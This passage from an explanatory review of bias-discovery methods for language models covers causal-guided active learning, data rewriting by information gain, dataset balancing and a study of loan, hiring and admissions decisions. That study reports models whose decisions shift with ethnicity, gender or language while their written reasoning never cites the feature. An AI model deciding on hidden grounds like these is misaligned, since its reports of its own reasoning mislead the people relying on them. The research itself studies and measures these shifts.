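where n is the number of answers other than "unknown" and b is how many of those match the stereotype. When a model nearly always chooses "unknown" on these questions, accuracy approaches 1 and the score approaches zero, whatever stereotypes the remaining answers reflect. Llama 3's score on them fell from 13.6 to 0.1 percent. On the answerable questions, where the formula omits the first factor, its score rose from 2.5 to 5.6 percent.

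Vicuna-7B failed in a different way. Its accuracy rose from 16.2 to 33.7 percent on UNQOVER but fell to 33.5 percent on BBQ, where its bias scores were almost exactly zero. Each question has three options, so guessing or always choosing the same letter would be expected to produce these results. The higher accuracy on UNQOVER may only mean that the model's answers no longer depended on the questions.

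Some results in the rerun favour causal-guided active learning. Mistral-7B and Llama 2 each improved in all four comparisons. Mistral-7B's largest gain was on UNQOVER without examples, from 33.1 to 67.5 percent. With examples, it rose from 57.8 to 87.0 percent on UNQOVER and from 70.5 to 81.9 percent on BBQ. Li and colleagues had a reason to favour their own method, which also had the advantage of a bias detector trained on BBQ questions. But their scores for causal-guided active learning match the original ones so closely that careless use is unlikely to explain its failures. The newest models in the rerun date from 2024, and stronger models may react differently to such prompts.

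### Three kinds of overlap in HANS

HANS is a better test than the stereotype datasets because no single answer is always right. Its pairs form three groups of equal size. In the lexical overlap group, all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise. In the subsequence group, they also appear consecutively, as "the banker laughed" does in "the judge near the banker laughed". In the constituent group, they form a complete phrase or clause, as "the lawyer slept" does in "if the lawyer slept, the judge left". In both examples, the hypothesis does not follow from the premise.

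| Prompt for Llama 2 | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 56.8 | 52.0 | 50.0 |
| With discovered descriptions | 65.9 | 52.6 | 48.1 |
| Ordinary examples | 63.6 | 47.0 | 48.6 |
| Wrongly answered examples | 74.0 | 54.8 | 49.2 |

The descriptions raised accuracy by 9.1 points in the lexical overlap group and 0.6 in the subsequence group, but lowered it by 1.9 in the constituent group. The average of these changes is the overall gain of 2.6 points. Accuracy improved most in the group that the description of overlap fits best, which is the study's most specific evidence that a description had the intended effect.

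Yet in all three groups, every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, so Llama 2 should have improved in every group if it had stopped treating overlap as a sign of entailment. Du and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's descriptions may not have been comprehensive enough to cover the constituent rule. That is possible, since a model could ignore scattered matching words and still be misled by a whole matching clause. If Llama 2 had stopped relying on overlap, its gain should come from the pairs in which the hypothesis does not follow from the premise. The published averages combine these with the pairs in which it does, so they cannot show whether this happened.

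The result also depends surprisingly little on the amount of data. When Du and colleagues repeated the search with a fifth of their MNLI sample, accuracy on HANS was 55.4 percent instead of 55.5. If the full sample had about 20,000 examples, the smaller one would have contained only about three exceptions to the strict overlap rule. The search may have relied on looser overlap, which has more exceptions. GPT-4 may also have needed very little evidence to name a bias that is well known to researchers on this task.

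### Controls that would test the descriptions

Putting an irrelevant feature in the same template would show how much of a gain comes from the instruction itself. For example, the prompt could state that the number of vowels in a response is not related to its correctness. If Llama 2 improved as much as it did with the statement about length, the content of the description would not matter. Bae and colleagues did something similar by adding a randomly chosen sentence from a collection of fair-minded responses to sensitive questions. This raised Llama 2's accuracy on UNQOVER only from 5.1 to 8.2 percent, but it raised the accuracy of the smaller version of FLAN-T5, an older model, from 41.5 to 65.9 percent. Many of these sentences warn against prejudice, so they are not wholly irrelevant, but they did not come from a search for the model's biases.

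It is harder to rule out that GPT-4 recognised the kind of question and named a bias described in its training data, because MNLI, HANS and BBQ were public well before the study, along with papers that discuss their biases. The phrase "cultural association of a name" is some evidence against this, since a model repeating BBQ's categories would more likely have written "religion" or "gender". Du and colleagues also had Qwen1.5-72B-Chat, an open model, write the descriptions. Llama 2 then scored within half a point of its earlier results on five datasets, but fell from 60.3 to 51.0 percent on UNQOVER. This shows that the method does not need GPT-4, but Qwen could have been trained on the same papers.

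Testing on unpublished data with an undocumented bias would rule out the possibility that GPT-4 was recalling known biases. An easier check would be to give GPT-4 random pairs from the same dataset, with the same claim that they share a bias. If its output still included length and overlap, those descriptions would not be coming from the selected pairs.

Du and colleagues did not measure how often the method reports a bias that isn't there. To do so, researchers would need datasets with known biases, ideally ones they had planted, and datasets in which they had removed or balanced the likely biases. They could then count how many planted biases the method found and how many of its other descriptions were wrong. This count is especially important because the instructions to GPT-4 assume that a shared bias exists.

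Accuracy can also fail to rise when a description is correct. The model may not be able to follow an instruction to ignore something, or the biased feature may happen to agree with the reference answers. Du and colleagues also found that accuracy fell when they put more than two helpful descriptions in one prompt. Combining the descriptions did not make them less true, so the fall must come from how the model handles a longer list of instructions.

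Changing the feature itself would avoid most of these difficulties. Du and colleagues already had the data to test for position bias this way, because they gave GPT-4 every pair of responses in both orders. They could have counted how often its verdict changed with the order, before and after the debiasing prompt. They report only its agreement with the human voters, which can rise for reasons unrelated to position.

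## Removing induced features from training data, and why open-ended dialogue was left out

Du and colleagues left the model unchanged and added a warning to its prompt. In their 2025 follow-up, Sun and colleagues changed the training data instead. For each task in a mixture of training datasets, they used causal-guided active learning to find biased features, took the top one, and rewrote examples until it carried no information about the answer. They then fine-tuned the model as usual on the rewritten data. They called the method information gain-guided causal intervention, where "intervention" refers to setting a feature's value from outside by rewriting.

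### From zero information gain to equal counts

Information gain measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For an answer Y and a biased feature B, it is

IG(Y, B) = H(Y) − H(Y | B)

H(Y) is the entropy of the answers, −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y). It equals 1 bit when two answers are equally common and 0 when the answer is always the same. H(Y | B) is the average entropy within groups of examples that share a value of B. The gain is zero only if the answers have the same distribution in every group, so that P(y | b) = P(y) for every answer y and every feature value b. If the answers are equally common in the whole dataset, zero gain requires them to be equally common in each group. The goal is therefore to have the same number of examples with each answer for each value of the feature, which a program can check by counting.

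Suppose a dataset has 1,000 film reviews, half of them negative, and the feature is whether a review contains a negation word such as "not".

| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| With a negation word | 300 | 100 |
| Without a negation word | 200 | 400 |

A model that looked only for negation words would classify 700 reviews correctly. The entropy is 0.81 bits in the first row and 0.92 in the second, which gives a weighted average of 0.88 and an information gain of about 0.12 bits.

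Suppose each rewrite changes whether a review contains a negation word but keeps its verdict. "Not worth seeing" might become "a waste of an evening". If x negative reviews lose their negation word and y positive reviews gain one, the first row becomes 300 − x and 100 + y. These are equal when x + y = 200. With 100 rewrites of each kind, the first row becomes 200 and 200, and the second becomes 300 and 300. The information gain is then zero, and a model that used only negation words would be right half the time. Balancing the table by deletion would have removed 400 reviews.

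With more answers and more feature values, there are many ways to reach equal counts. Sun and colleagues use a linear program, a standard technique for optimising a quantity under linear constraints, to find the way that needs the fewest rewrites. Some features, such as word overlap, vary by degree, so Sun and colleagues first divide them into ranges.

### Results for two small models

The table compares Llama 3.1 8B after fine-tuning on the original mixture and after fine-tuning on the rewritten one. Scores are in percent. SNLI is an older inference dataset whose premises are image captions, and TruthfulQA contains questions that many people answer with a popular misconception.

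| Dataset | Original data | Rewritten data |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 71.2 | 75.2 |
| HANS | 69.4 | 72.3 |
| PAWS | 62.2 | 65.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 44.7 | 52.8 |

Scores for sentiment and ordinary question answering changed little. Sun and colleagues also ran the comparison on Gemma 2 9B, a Google model of similar size, so the experiments cover two model families but only small models.

The gains on HANS and PAWS would be expected if the model relied less on word overlap, since both datasets contain many pairs in which overlap is misleading. The largest gain is harder to explain, because it is not obvious why balancing overlap in sentence pairs, or emotional words in reviews, should make a model less likely to repeat misconceptions.

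Apart from its effect on balance, rewriting also adds new wording and may make the text cleaner. Sun and colleagues did not test rewriting on its own. A control could rewrite the same number of randomly chosen examples without changing the counts. If TruthfulQA scores improved as much with that control, the gain would come from the new text rather than from removing a bias.

The HANS score also depends on more than overlap. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) reports tests of models trained on MNLI, using pairs with high overlap but no entailment. The language model RoBERTa-large got 93.6 percent of such pairs from MNLI right, but only 56.2 percent of those from HANS. For the smaller BERT-base, the figures were 82.5 and 12.9 percent. Many HANS pairs use constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as the passive voice, so a model can fail on them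 because it has not learned the grammar. A gain of 2.9 points may therefore partly reflect a better grasp of grammar.

### Legitimate evidence on the list of biases

Sun and colleagues set out to balance features including semantic similarity for inference and words such as "tragic" for sentiment. Both are questionable as biases, because a sentence that follows from another often resembles it in meaning, and a reviewer who calls a film "a tragic waste of talent" has given an opinion of it. Still, neither feature determines the answer on its own. "The actor paid the judge" is close in meaning to "the judge paid the actor" but doesn't follow from it, and "tragic" may describe the plot of a film that the reviewer loved.

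Joshi and colleagues describe such cases with two probabilities from the theory of causation. The probability of necessity is the chance that an example's answer would change if the feature were replaced by something else that fits the context. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different answer would produce the answer in question. A director's name in a film review has low values for both, because replacing Spielberg with someone else does not change the review's verdict. Joshi and colleagues call such features irrelevant. The word "not" often has high necessity and low sufficiency. Given the premise that a difference grows large over time, "the differential will not grow" is a contradiction, which a reader could not tell without seeing the "not". But adding "not" to an arbitrary sentence does not generally make it a contradiction.

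Words like "not" and "tragic" don't fit well into the categories of non-predictive, causal and biased features, because they help determine the answer together with the words around them. Word overlap is similar. If the premise and hypothesis are both "the actor paid the doctor", changing one word of the hypothesis usually destroys the entailment, unless the new word is a synonym. Joshi and colleagues therefore count overlap as necessary but insufficient, even though it is the standard example of a shortcut.

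Their experiments suggest that balancing works differently on the two types. They added "!!" to some MNLI examples as an irrelevant feature, and in a separate experiment grouped examples by high or low overlap. In each case they balanced the answers within each group, trained a model on one group and tested it on the other. The exclamation marks made little difference. But models trained on high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap pairs, especially where the answer was entailment, even though overlap did not predict the answer in their training data. The two groups require different knowledge: a high-overlap pair may depend on "the whole week" meaning "the entire week", and a low-overlap pair on the fact that northern Canada is cold.

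Erasing a necessary feature does more damage. Joshi and colleagues used a procedure that repeatedly alters a model's internal vectors until a simple classifier can no longer detect a chosen feature in them. When they erased overlap, accuracy dropped sharply on high-overlap pairs without entailment, where relying on overlap leads to mistakes. Erasing the exclamation marks had no significant effect. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2020) proves for a linear model that knowing how the spurious feature and the answers are distributed is never enough to guarantee that removing the feature will reduce the error, even if the dataset is balanced.

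Sun and colleagues balance features rather than erasing them, so a model trained on their data can still learn that "tragic" before "waste" is a bad sign. But the model loses a word's default reading, the one to use when the context doesn't settle the meaning. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that understanding language depends on such defaults, because texts leave so much unstated. "Amazing" usually signals approval, so a reader with no other evidence should assume that it does. A model that had seen "amazing" equally often in good and bad reviews would have no reason to assume this. Sentiment scores barely changed after the rewriting, which indicates that it did little harm of this kind, at least on the datasets tested, but gives no sign that the sentiment features were biases worth removing.

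### Combinations of balanced features

A dataset can be balanced for each feature individually and still allow a shortcut based on a combination of two features. Schwartz and Stanovsky give an example with four training texts.

| Text | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each of the four words occurs once in a positive text and once in a negative one, so its information gain is zero. The pair of words determines the answer, so its gain is 1 bit. A model could learn English from these texts or memorise the pairs. One that memorised "very good" as positive would get "not very good" wrong.

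Balancing the pairs as well would prevent the memorising but leave nothing to learn, since the pair of words also gives each text its meaning. Schwartz and Stanovsky conclude that too little balancing leaves shortcuts while too much removes the signal, and they doubt that a useful middle point always exists. Information gain cannot locate such a point, because it is just as high for a combination that carries the meaning as for one that merely occurs alongside the answer.

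Rewriting can even create a combination of this kind. In the film review example, every rewritten review with a negation word is positive, and every rewritten review without one is negative. If the program that rewrites them has a recognisable style, a model could use style and negation together to classify all 200 rewritten reviews correctly. In the 800 untouched reviews, negation is still linked to negative reviews, and the negation rule is right for 500 of them. The model would then get 700 of the 1,000 reviews right, exactly as many as before the balancing. Whether a real model would pick up the style is an empirical question, but the counts for negation alone could not reveal the combination.

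Natural examples also tend to have several biased features at once. Many of the same researchers examined this in *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (Sun, Kan and colleagues, 2025), later revised to include newer models. They first checked which features still affected GPT-5.1, using MNLI pairs chosen so that the three answers were equally common. It answered "entailment" for 40.7 percent of the pairs with high semantic similarity and 24.7 percent of those with low similarity. They then wrote templates for 6,000 new pairs that each combine five features associated with "entailment": high overlap, high similarity, a hypothesis much shorter than the premise, a speculative word such as "might", and a man in a mostly male occupation. Another 6,000 pairs each combine three of the five. The table gives accuracy in percent when the models answered directly and when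 they reasoned at length first.

| Model | Three biases, direct → with reasoning | Five biases, direct → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 68.6 → 71.4 | 53.2 → 53.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.5 → 81.7 | 54.7 → 56.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 70.7 → 87.9 | 55.8 → 57.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.9 → 82.3 | 61.1 → 63.4 |

Every model's score falls sharply from three biases to five, but part of the fall may come from how the pairs are labelled. In the neutral pairs with five biases, the premise describes someone with a unisex name, such as Alex, and the hypothesis says what "he" might do. These pairs are labelled "neutral" because Alex could be a woman. Many readers would take "he" to mean Alex and answer "entailment". A model that did so would get a third of the pairs wrong and score at most 66.7 percent, not far above the best result in the table. This would also explain why reasoning helped GPT-5.1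 so much with three biases and hardly at all with five. Labelling does not explain the whole fall, because the models also made many more mistakes on contradictions than on entailments, and the reading of "he" does not matter for contradictions.

Existing remedies helped modestly. With no examples in the prompt, causal-guided active learning raised accuracy on the five-bias pairs from 53.2 to 54.8 percent for Qwen3-235B and from 46.7 to 52.2 percent for Gemma 3 27B. Adding three ordinary examples to the prompt, without any debiasing, raised Gemma to 59.6 percent. The comparison does not include the rewriting method, so it is still unknown how well a model trained on rewritten data would handle several biases at once.

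Two biases can also favour different answers. Sun, Kan and colleagues selected SNLI pairs with high semantic similarity, which favours "entailment", and low word overlap, which favours "neutral". Llama 3.1 8B scored 65.3 percent on these pairs, compared with 64.9 percent on pairs with only the first feature and 61.2 percent on pairs with only the second. The differences are small, and the groups may differ in other ways. But if two biases do partly cancel, removing only the top feature for a task could leave nothing to offset the other bias and make some answers worse.

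### Other methods that name biases in words

The rewriting needs a feature that a program can recognise and change, so a list of suspicious examples or an attention mask would not be enough. Sun and colleagues describe causal-guided active learning as the only automatic method that yields interpretable biased features. That is too broad unless it refers only to language models, because researchers working on image classifiers had already built methods that name biases in words. One of them, Bias-to-Text, captions the images that a classifier gets wrong and extracts the keywords the captions share. Like causal-guided active learning, it starts from mistakes and needs the correct answers.

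*Classifier-to-Bias* (Guimard, D'Incà and colleagues, 2025) names a classifier's biases without needing a dataset labelled with correct answers. It starts with a description of the task and the names of the classes. For a class such as "birdhouse", a language model proposes attributes that might matter, such as shape, with the values rectangular, cylindrical and spherical, and writes a caption for each value. A search program then retrieves 20 images per caption, from the web or a large image collection, and the classifier labels them. The bias score for a value is the classifier's accuracy on those images minus its average accuracy on the images for the other values. If a classifier recognised 90 percent of rectangular birdhouses, 75 percent of cylindrical ones and 60 percent of spherical ones, the score for "rectangular" would be 0.90 − 0.675, or 0.225.

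This reverses the order of causal-guided active learning. The language model first generates candidate descriptions without being given any mistakes, and the classifier's behaviour then determines which ones are kept. Measuring that behaviour helps guard against plausible but false descriptions, though this depends on the search returning images that fit the captions.

Guimard and colleagues scored their method against biases that they could compute from existing annotations. On photographs of celebrities, it found 11 to 12 percent of these biases with the right direction, compared with 4.5 percent for Bias-to-Text, and another 7 to 8 percent with the wrong direction. On ImageNet photographs of everyday objects, it found 7.5 to 11.2 percent with the right direction and 7.2 to 12.0 percent with the wrong one. So on ImageNet, the method could identify an attribute that mattered but was no better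 than chance at telling whether it helped or hurt the classifier. Guimard and colleagues attribute the wrong directions mainly to noisy image retrieval. The many misses are weaker evidence against the method, because a proposed bias counted as a match only if its wording was very close to the annotation.

### Why LIMA has no standard answers

Classifier-to-Bias needs no human labels, but it still relies on knowing that a picture retrieved for "birdhouse" should receive that label. The LIMA dataset has no comparable known answers. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) collected 1,000 prompts with good responses to teach a language model how to behave as an assistant, including requests for practical advice, poems and short stories. Sun and colleagues describe the data as multi-turn conversation, which is slightly inexact, since the 1,000 main examples are single exchanges and Zhou and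 colleagues added only 30 longer dialogues. Sun and colleagues' reason for leaving the data out, the lack of a standard answer, also applies to single exchanges such as a request for a love poem.

LIMA may well contain biased features. Its 200 wikiHow examples pair how-to questions with responses that average 1,811 tokens, compared with about 530 for the examples from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange and 334 for those the researchers wrote. A model could learn to answer any how-to question at great length, even when one sentence would do. People can notice this without marking any answers right or wrong, but only if they think to compare lengths.

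The discovery algorithm cannot make such a comparison because it checks only whether two answers are the same. For example, Zhou and colleagues asked two versions of their model where a scientist with a new time machine would travel first, then asked for a fictional essay about it. One version wrote about the 1969 Moon landing and the other about ancient Egypt. Suppose both essays are good, the Egyptian one is the reference, and the model under study writes the one about the Moon landing. Every step of the algorithm then fails under the exact string matching that Du and colleagues used.

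| Step | What the step requires | What happens with essays |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexample pair | Different correct answers | Any two essays differ, so the step excludes nothing |
| Predictive criterion | An output that matches its reference | No essay matches word for word, so no pair passes |
| Influential criterion | A wrong output, with low probability for the reference | Every essay counts as a clear mistake |
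| Typical criterion | The same output for both examples | No two outputs match |
| Description by GPT-4 | A mark on each example as right or wrong | Every example carries the mark "wrong" |
| Balancing the data | Several examples with each answer | Each answer occurs only once |

The first step produces false evidence of a bias. Two copies of the time-machine prompt, one paired with each essay, have identical hidden states but different "correct" answers. Under the definition of a counterexample pair, this is the clearest possible evidence of a bias, but the hidden states share only the prompt itself. Inferring a shared bias from similar states assumes that a prompt's meaning determines its answer, which isn't true here.

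Low probability no longer indicates a mistake either. If a model gave each token of a 334-token reference response a probability of one half, which is confident for ordinary prose, the whole response would have a probability of about 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. Any threshold suited to short labels would flag every example. The hidden state is also less informative, because the model uses it to produce only the next word, which is the answer in a classification task but may be "I" or "Sure" in an essay.

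Information gain also fails as a measure when all the answers in a dataset are different, because each answer then identifies its example and therefore the value of every feature in it. IG(Y, B) equals H(B), the entropy of the feature, for any feature. Whether a prompt has an even number of letters would have a gain of about 1 bit, eight times that of the negation words in the film reviews. No rewriting could reduce this gain to zero while each essay stayed unique, because an essay that occurs once can appear with only one value of the feature.

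### Substitutes for a standard answer

Du and colleagues wrote their criteria with a general similarity function, so a softer measure could replace exact matching. One candidate is embedding similarity, which converts each text into a vector and compares the vectors. This mainly measures what the texts are about, so the lunar and Egyptian essays would score as different even if they were equally good. In a later turn of the same conversation, the model rewrote the lunar essay and had Buzz Aldrin step onto the Moon before Neil Armstrong. A corrected copy would be the same text with the two names swapped, and most embeddings would rate the two versions as almost identical.

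A similarity cut-off is also hard to justify. Sun, Kan and colleagues measured semantic similarity with BERTScore, which compares the words of two texts by their vectors. They counted scores above 0.88 as high and below 0.83 as low, and chose these limits so that about 15 percent of MNLI fell outside them. Guimard and colleagues set their threshold at 0.9 by trial to avoid too many false matches. Semantic similarity is also one of the biases in inference reported in the work on causal-guided active learning, so using it to decide which answers agree would build a suspected shortcut into the search.

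A judge model, a language model that rates responses, comes closer to what is needed. On 50 pairs of responses, Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people 78 to 79 percent of the time, while people agreed with one another 78 to 82 percent of the time. A judge model could therefore determine whether the lunar essay is good enough to count as correct, which would make the predictive criterion usable. The definition of a counterexample pair would still be a problem, because it requires two correct answers to differ. Two good essays differ in content but are alike in quality, and the task doesn't determine which comparison should count.

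Any bias the judge shares with the model under study, such as a preference for length, would also go undetected, as it would with human voters. This concern remains with newer judges. In *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), Lee, Park and Im changed questions, images and responses in controlled ways and found that many judge models for images and text gave unstable ratings even when the changes did not affect the meaning.

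The remaining candidate is likelihood, the probability that the model gives to the reference response, adjusted for length. It needs no second model. However, Zhou and colleagues found that as they trained LIMA, its perplexity on 2,000 held-out Stack Exchange examples rose, meaning that it gave the reference answers lower probability, even though its own responses improved according to ChatGPT's ratings. They gave up on perplexity and chose among versions of the model by hand, using 50 prompts. This evidence comes from one model during training, and the ratings came from another language model, so likelihood might work better elsewhere. But a model scores well by predicting the wording of one particular response, and its score does not improve if it would have written a different but equally good essay about the Moon.

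### Turning open-ended responses into a choice

Causal-guided active learning did work with open-ended questions when the task was to compare two finished responses. In Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench, the only possible answers are A, B and "tie", so it is again clear whether two answers match, and every criterion applies. The lunar and Egyptian essays could be responses A and B without anyone having to decide whether they were the same essay.

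The search finds biases in how a model judges responses. A model that prefers longer responses may also write longer ones, but the search does not test this. It would also miss any habit that both responses in a comparison share, such as opening with the same phrase.

Asking a model to choose between lettered options can introduce shortcuts. In *ABCD* (2026), researchers built multiple-choice questions out of random words and picked one of the four options at random as correct. Guessing should give 25 percent, but several of the 13 open models tested scored above 95 percent by exploiting patterns in the test format. When a search on A, B and "tie" finds that a model prefers the second response, the format may be causing that preference, and the model may not show it when it handles the same two essays in another setting.

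## Testing proposed biases in hiring, loan and admissions decisions

A search for biases doesn't need reference answers if it compares a model's decisions with one another. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave language models two versions of the same loan application that differed in one feature, such as the applicant's gender. If a model approves one version more often across many applications, the feature affects its decisions. The method uses only the models' responses, so unlike causal-guided active learning, it also works on closed models.

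As in Guimard and colleagues' work on image classifiers, a language model first proposes features that might matter, and an experiment then tests each one. With text, a language model can edit the input directly, so there is no need to search for examples that fit each description.

The experiments cover three yes-or-no tasks. In the hiring task, the model decides whether to interview a candidate, given a job description and one of 1,336 resumes. The other two tasks use 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications, which the researchers generated from public data. They tested seven models from 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and two sizes of Google's Gemma 3.

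Arcuschin and colleagues call any systematic shift in decisions a bias, so the biases they find can involve features that should affect the decision. They report a shift only if the model usually omits the feature from its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before deciding.

### From 30 inputs to a list of candidates

A program first converts each input into a vector and sorts the inputs into ten clusters of similar texts. It gives three inputs from each cluster, 30 in total, to OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which proposes features that could influence the decision. The prompt asks what a "malicious or biased human" might rely on and draws attention to things that should not matter, such as protected attributes, so it is unsurprising that o3 proposed gender and race. For each feature, o3 also writes an instruction for adding it to a text and another for removing or reversing it.

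o3 receives none of the responses from the models under study. A candidate therefore can't get onto the list because of a chance pattern in the same responses that later serve to test it. The drawback is that o3 can't notice anything odd in a model's behaviour. Causal-guided active learning, which starts from mistakes, could in principle lead to a feature that nobody would have guessed.

After removing duplicates, the researchers had 556 candidate biases across the three tasks. GPT-4.1-mini then wrote two counterfactual variations of each input, one with the feature and one without it or with its opposite. For gender, it might change "He/him" to "She/her" or "Neil" to "Neila" on a resume.

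Such edits can change more than intended, so GPT-5.2 rated up to 100 pairs per candidate bias on a five-point scale for how cleanly they isolated the feature. A candidate was kept only if at least 75 percent of its pairs scored 4 or 5, which removed 235 of the 556 candidates, or 42 percent. One was the prestige of an applicant's school. Some edits replaced a bachelor's degree from Harvard with an associate degree from a community college, which changes the level of the degree as well as the school.

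### Counting flipped decisions

The model under study responds once to each version. Suppose a program tests whether formal language helps loan applicants, and the model decides on 200 pairs as follows (the counts are invented).

| | Casual version approved | Casual version rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Formal version approved | 104 | 16 |
| Formal version rejected | 4 | 76 |

The model approves 120 formal applications (60 percent) and 108 casual ones (54 percent), so the effect is 6 percentage points. McNemar's test ignores the 180 pairs in which both versions got the same decision. If tone had no effect, each of the 20 flipped pairs would be equally likely to favour either version, like the toss of a coin. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 16 to 4, in either direction, is

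p = 2 × [C(20,16) + C(20,17) + C(20,18) + C(20,19) + C(20,20)] / 2²⁰ ≈ 0.012

where C(20,k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 20 pairs. For a single candidate, this would meet the usual threshold of 0.05.

With 50 candidates, however, we would expect two or three to pass that threshold by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of candidates. This gives 0.001 here, so the result for tone is not yet significant. The correction keeps the chance of any false finding among the 50 at about 5 percent or less.

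The program collects more evidence in stages, beginning with about 200 inputs and adding larger batches. Testing repeatedly gives chance more opportunities to produce a significant result, so the early thresholds are much stricter. Arcuschin and colleagues use the O'Brien-Fleming rule from clinical trials:

αₛ = 2(1 − Φ(z/√t))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, t is the share of the available inputs used so far, and z is the critical value for the corrected threshold, which is 3.29 for a threshold of 0.001. If 1,600 applications are available, the threshold after 800 is about 0.000003. A split of 64 to 16 at that point, the same proportion as before, has a p-value of about 0.00000006, so the program can stop and record an effect. The program also drops a candidate if its estimated chance of becoming significant falls below 1 percent.

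Stopping early saved about a third of the cost. The whole study cost $5,043, or about $97 for each bias it reported.

### Features that the models cite openly

GPT-5-mini checks whether a model's reasoning cites the feature as a reason for the decision. It drops a candidate if more than 30 percent of responses to the original inputs cite the feature this way, and later applies the same limit to the reasoning behind flipped decisions.

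In one flipped pair, Claude Sonnet 4 evaluated a loan application from a 55-year-old janitor with an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, the model wrote that the income was exceptionally high for a janitor and might indicate fraud, and it rejected him. When the application described him as African American, the model called the same income strong and approved the loan. Neither explanation gave ethnicity as a reason. One pair is weak evidence, because the researchers sampled responses with some randomness and the model might have decided differently on an identical application. But across 1,490 pairs, the approval rate was 6.0 percentage points higher for the version with the minority ethnicity.

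These checks removed most of the candidates. For six of the seven models, 47 percent of the candidates without a reported effect failed the first check and 36 percent failed the second. The remaining 17 percent failed because the decisions did not shift enough. The paper's results tables label the first two groups as significant effects that the model cited, although the first group was never tested for significance.

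This filter removes some of the largest effects. Moving a job candidate's address from a distant country to the city of the job raised acceptance by 20 points, but the responses discussed location openly, so the effect was excluded. The filter makes sense if the aim is to find influences that someone reading the reasoning would miss. The same experiment could be run without it to look for everything that influences the decisions.

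The filter also makes models hard to compare. Grok 4.1 Fast had no reported biases in admissions, where the first check removed 87 percent of its candidate biases. For one candidate bias concerning race, Grok cited the feature in 67.5 percent of responses and GPT-4.1 in 6 percent. Only GPT-4.1 therefore has a reported bias, although Grok's decisions may depend on race just as much.

Two of the researchers labelled 100 responses by hand to test the checker, GPT-5-mini. Their agreement with each other, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.74, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The checker matched their consensus in 84 percent of cases. It more often marked a citation the researchers did not see than missed one they did, so the method is more likely to miss hidden biases than to report open ones as hidden.

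### Gender, race, Spanish and formal tone

The method reported 52 biases, counting each combination of feature, model and task separately. The effects ranged from 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points and averaged 3.4. The table shows how many of the seven models had at least one bias of each kind.

| Task | Favouring women | Favouring racial or ethnic minorities | Other biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 5 | 5 | Spanish fluency (1) |
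| Loans | 5 | 2 | Good English (3), formal tone (2), minority religion (1) |
| Admissions | 3 | 4 | None |

Some of the 52 findings are different signals of the same attribute. Claude Sonnet 4's six findings in hiring, for instance, are four ways of signalling gender and two of signalling race.

Karvonen and Marks had already found gender and race effects by hand on the same resumes, so recovering those effects is a reasonable check on the method. The effects Karvonen and Marks found were larger, at 6 to 12 points. Arcuschin and colleagues attribute the difference to having the models reason before deciding, which Karvonen and Marks had also found to reduce bias.

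None of the reported gender or race effects favoured men or the majority group. The researchers suggest that safety training may have overcorrected for discrimination, but they have no direct evidence for this. The hiring task used only one software engineering job, so it can't show whether the preference for women would hold for a job such as nursing.

The main new findings concern language. Fluency in Spanish raised the interview rate by 4.0 points for Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B, although the job description did not ask for it. To find out whether the effect came from the language skill or an ethnic association, the researchers tested Spanish, French, German and Mandarin on four other models, with 200 resumes each. Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5.0 points, whereas the effects of French and German ranged from −2.5 to 2.0. Mandarin raised acceptance by 5.5 points on one model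 and had no effect on another. These results give some support to an ethnic association, but none of the four languages passed the full procedure, and the comparison did not include QwQ-32B.

The edits that added Spanish fluency sometimes added experience too. One resume gained both fluency and a history of translating documents, which an employer could reasonably value.

Formal language raised loan approvals by 3.3 points for the smaller Gemma model and 4.4 for the larger. In the example for the larger model, the casual applicant wants a vacation to relax and have "some great times", while the formal applicant wants a "much-needed vacation" so that the family can recharge. The edit changed the stated purpose of the loan as well as the tone, and the model's reasoning focused on that purpose when it rejected the casual version. GPT-5.2's quality filter had let this candidate through.

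Neither language effect seems to hold across hiring, loans and admissions. In follow-up tests, Spanish fluency had no significant effect on loans or admissions, and formal tone had none on hiring. Good English had a much larger effect in hiring (21.5 points) than in loans, but the model cited it openly.

### Why a third of the confidence intervals include zero

Only 35 of the 52 reported effects (67 percent) have 95 percent confidence intervals that exclude zero, even though every effect had to pass a much stricter test than the usual 5 percent threshold. The most likely explanation is that the intervals don't account for the pairing between the two versions of each application. Arcuschin and colleagues calculated them with the Agresti-Caffo method, which is meant for two independent groups.

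In the invented example, the Agresti-Caffo interval for the 6-point effect runs from about −4 to 16 points. Most of that width comes from differences between applicants, some of whom would be approved and others rejected whatever the tone of their application. These differences cancel out when each application is compared with an edited copy of itself. An interval based on these pairs runs from about 2 to 10 points and excludes zero, which agrees with McNemar's test.

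The real results follow the same pattern. The interval given for Claude Sonnet 4's 6.0-point ethnicity effect is 2.7 to 9.3 points, but McNemar's test gave a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻¹³, which corresponds to a narrower paired interval of roughly 4.4 to 7.6 points. The 67 percent figure therefore understates the strength of the evidence that the decisions shifted.

The sizes of the effects are less certain, and the true shifts are probably somewhat smaller on average than the reported ones. When only the clearest results count, effects that chance has exaggerated are more likely to get through, and stopping as soon as a result is significant adds to this. Arcuschin and colleagues describe the sizes as lower bounds because strict thresholds suppress borderline findings, but that argument applies only to the number of biases, since real ones can fall short of the threshold.

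### Planted biases and repeated runs

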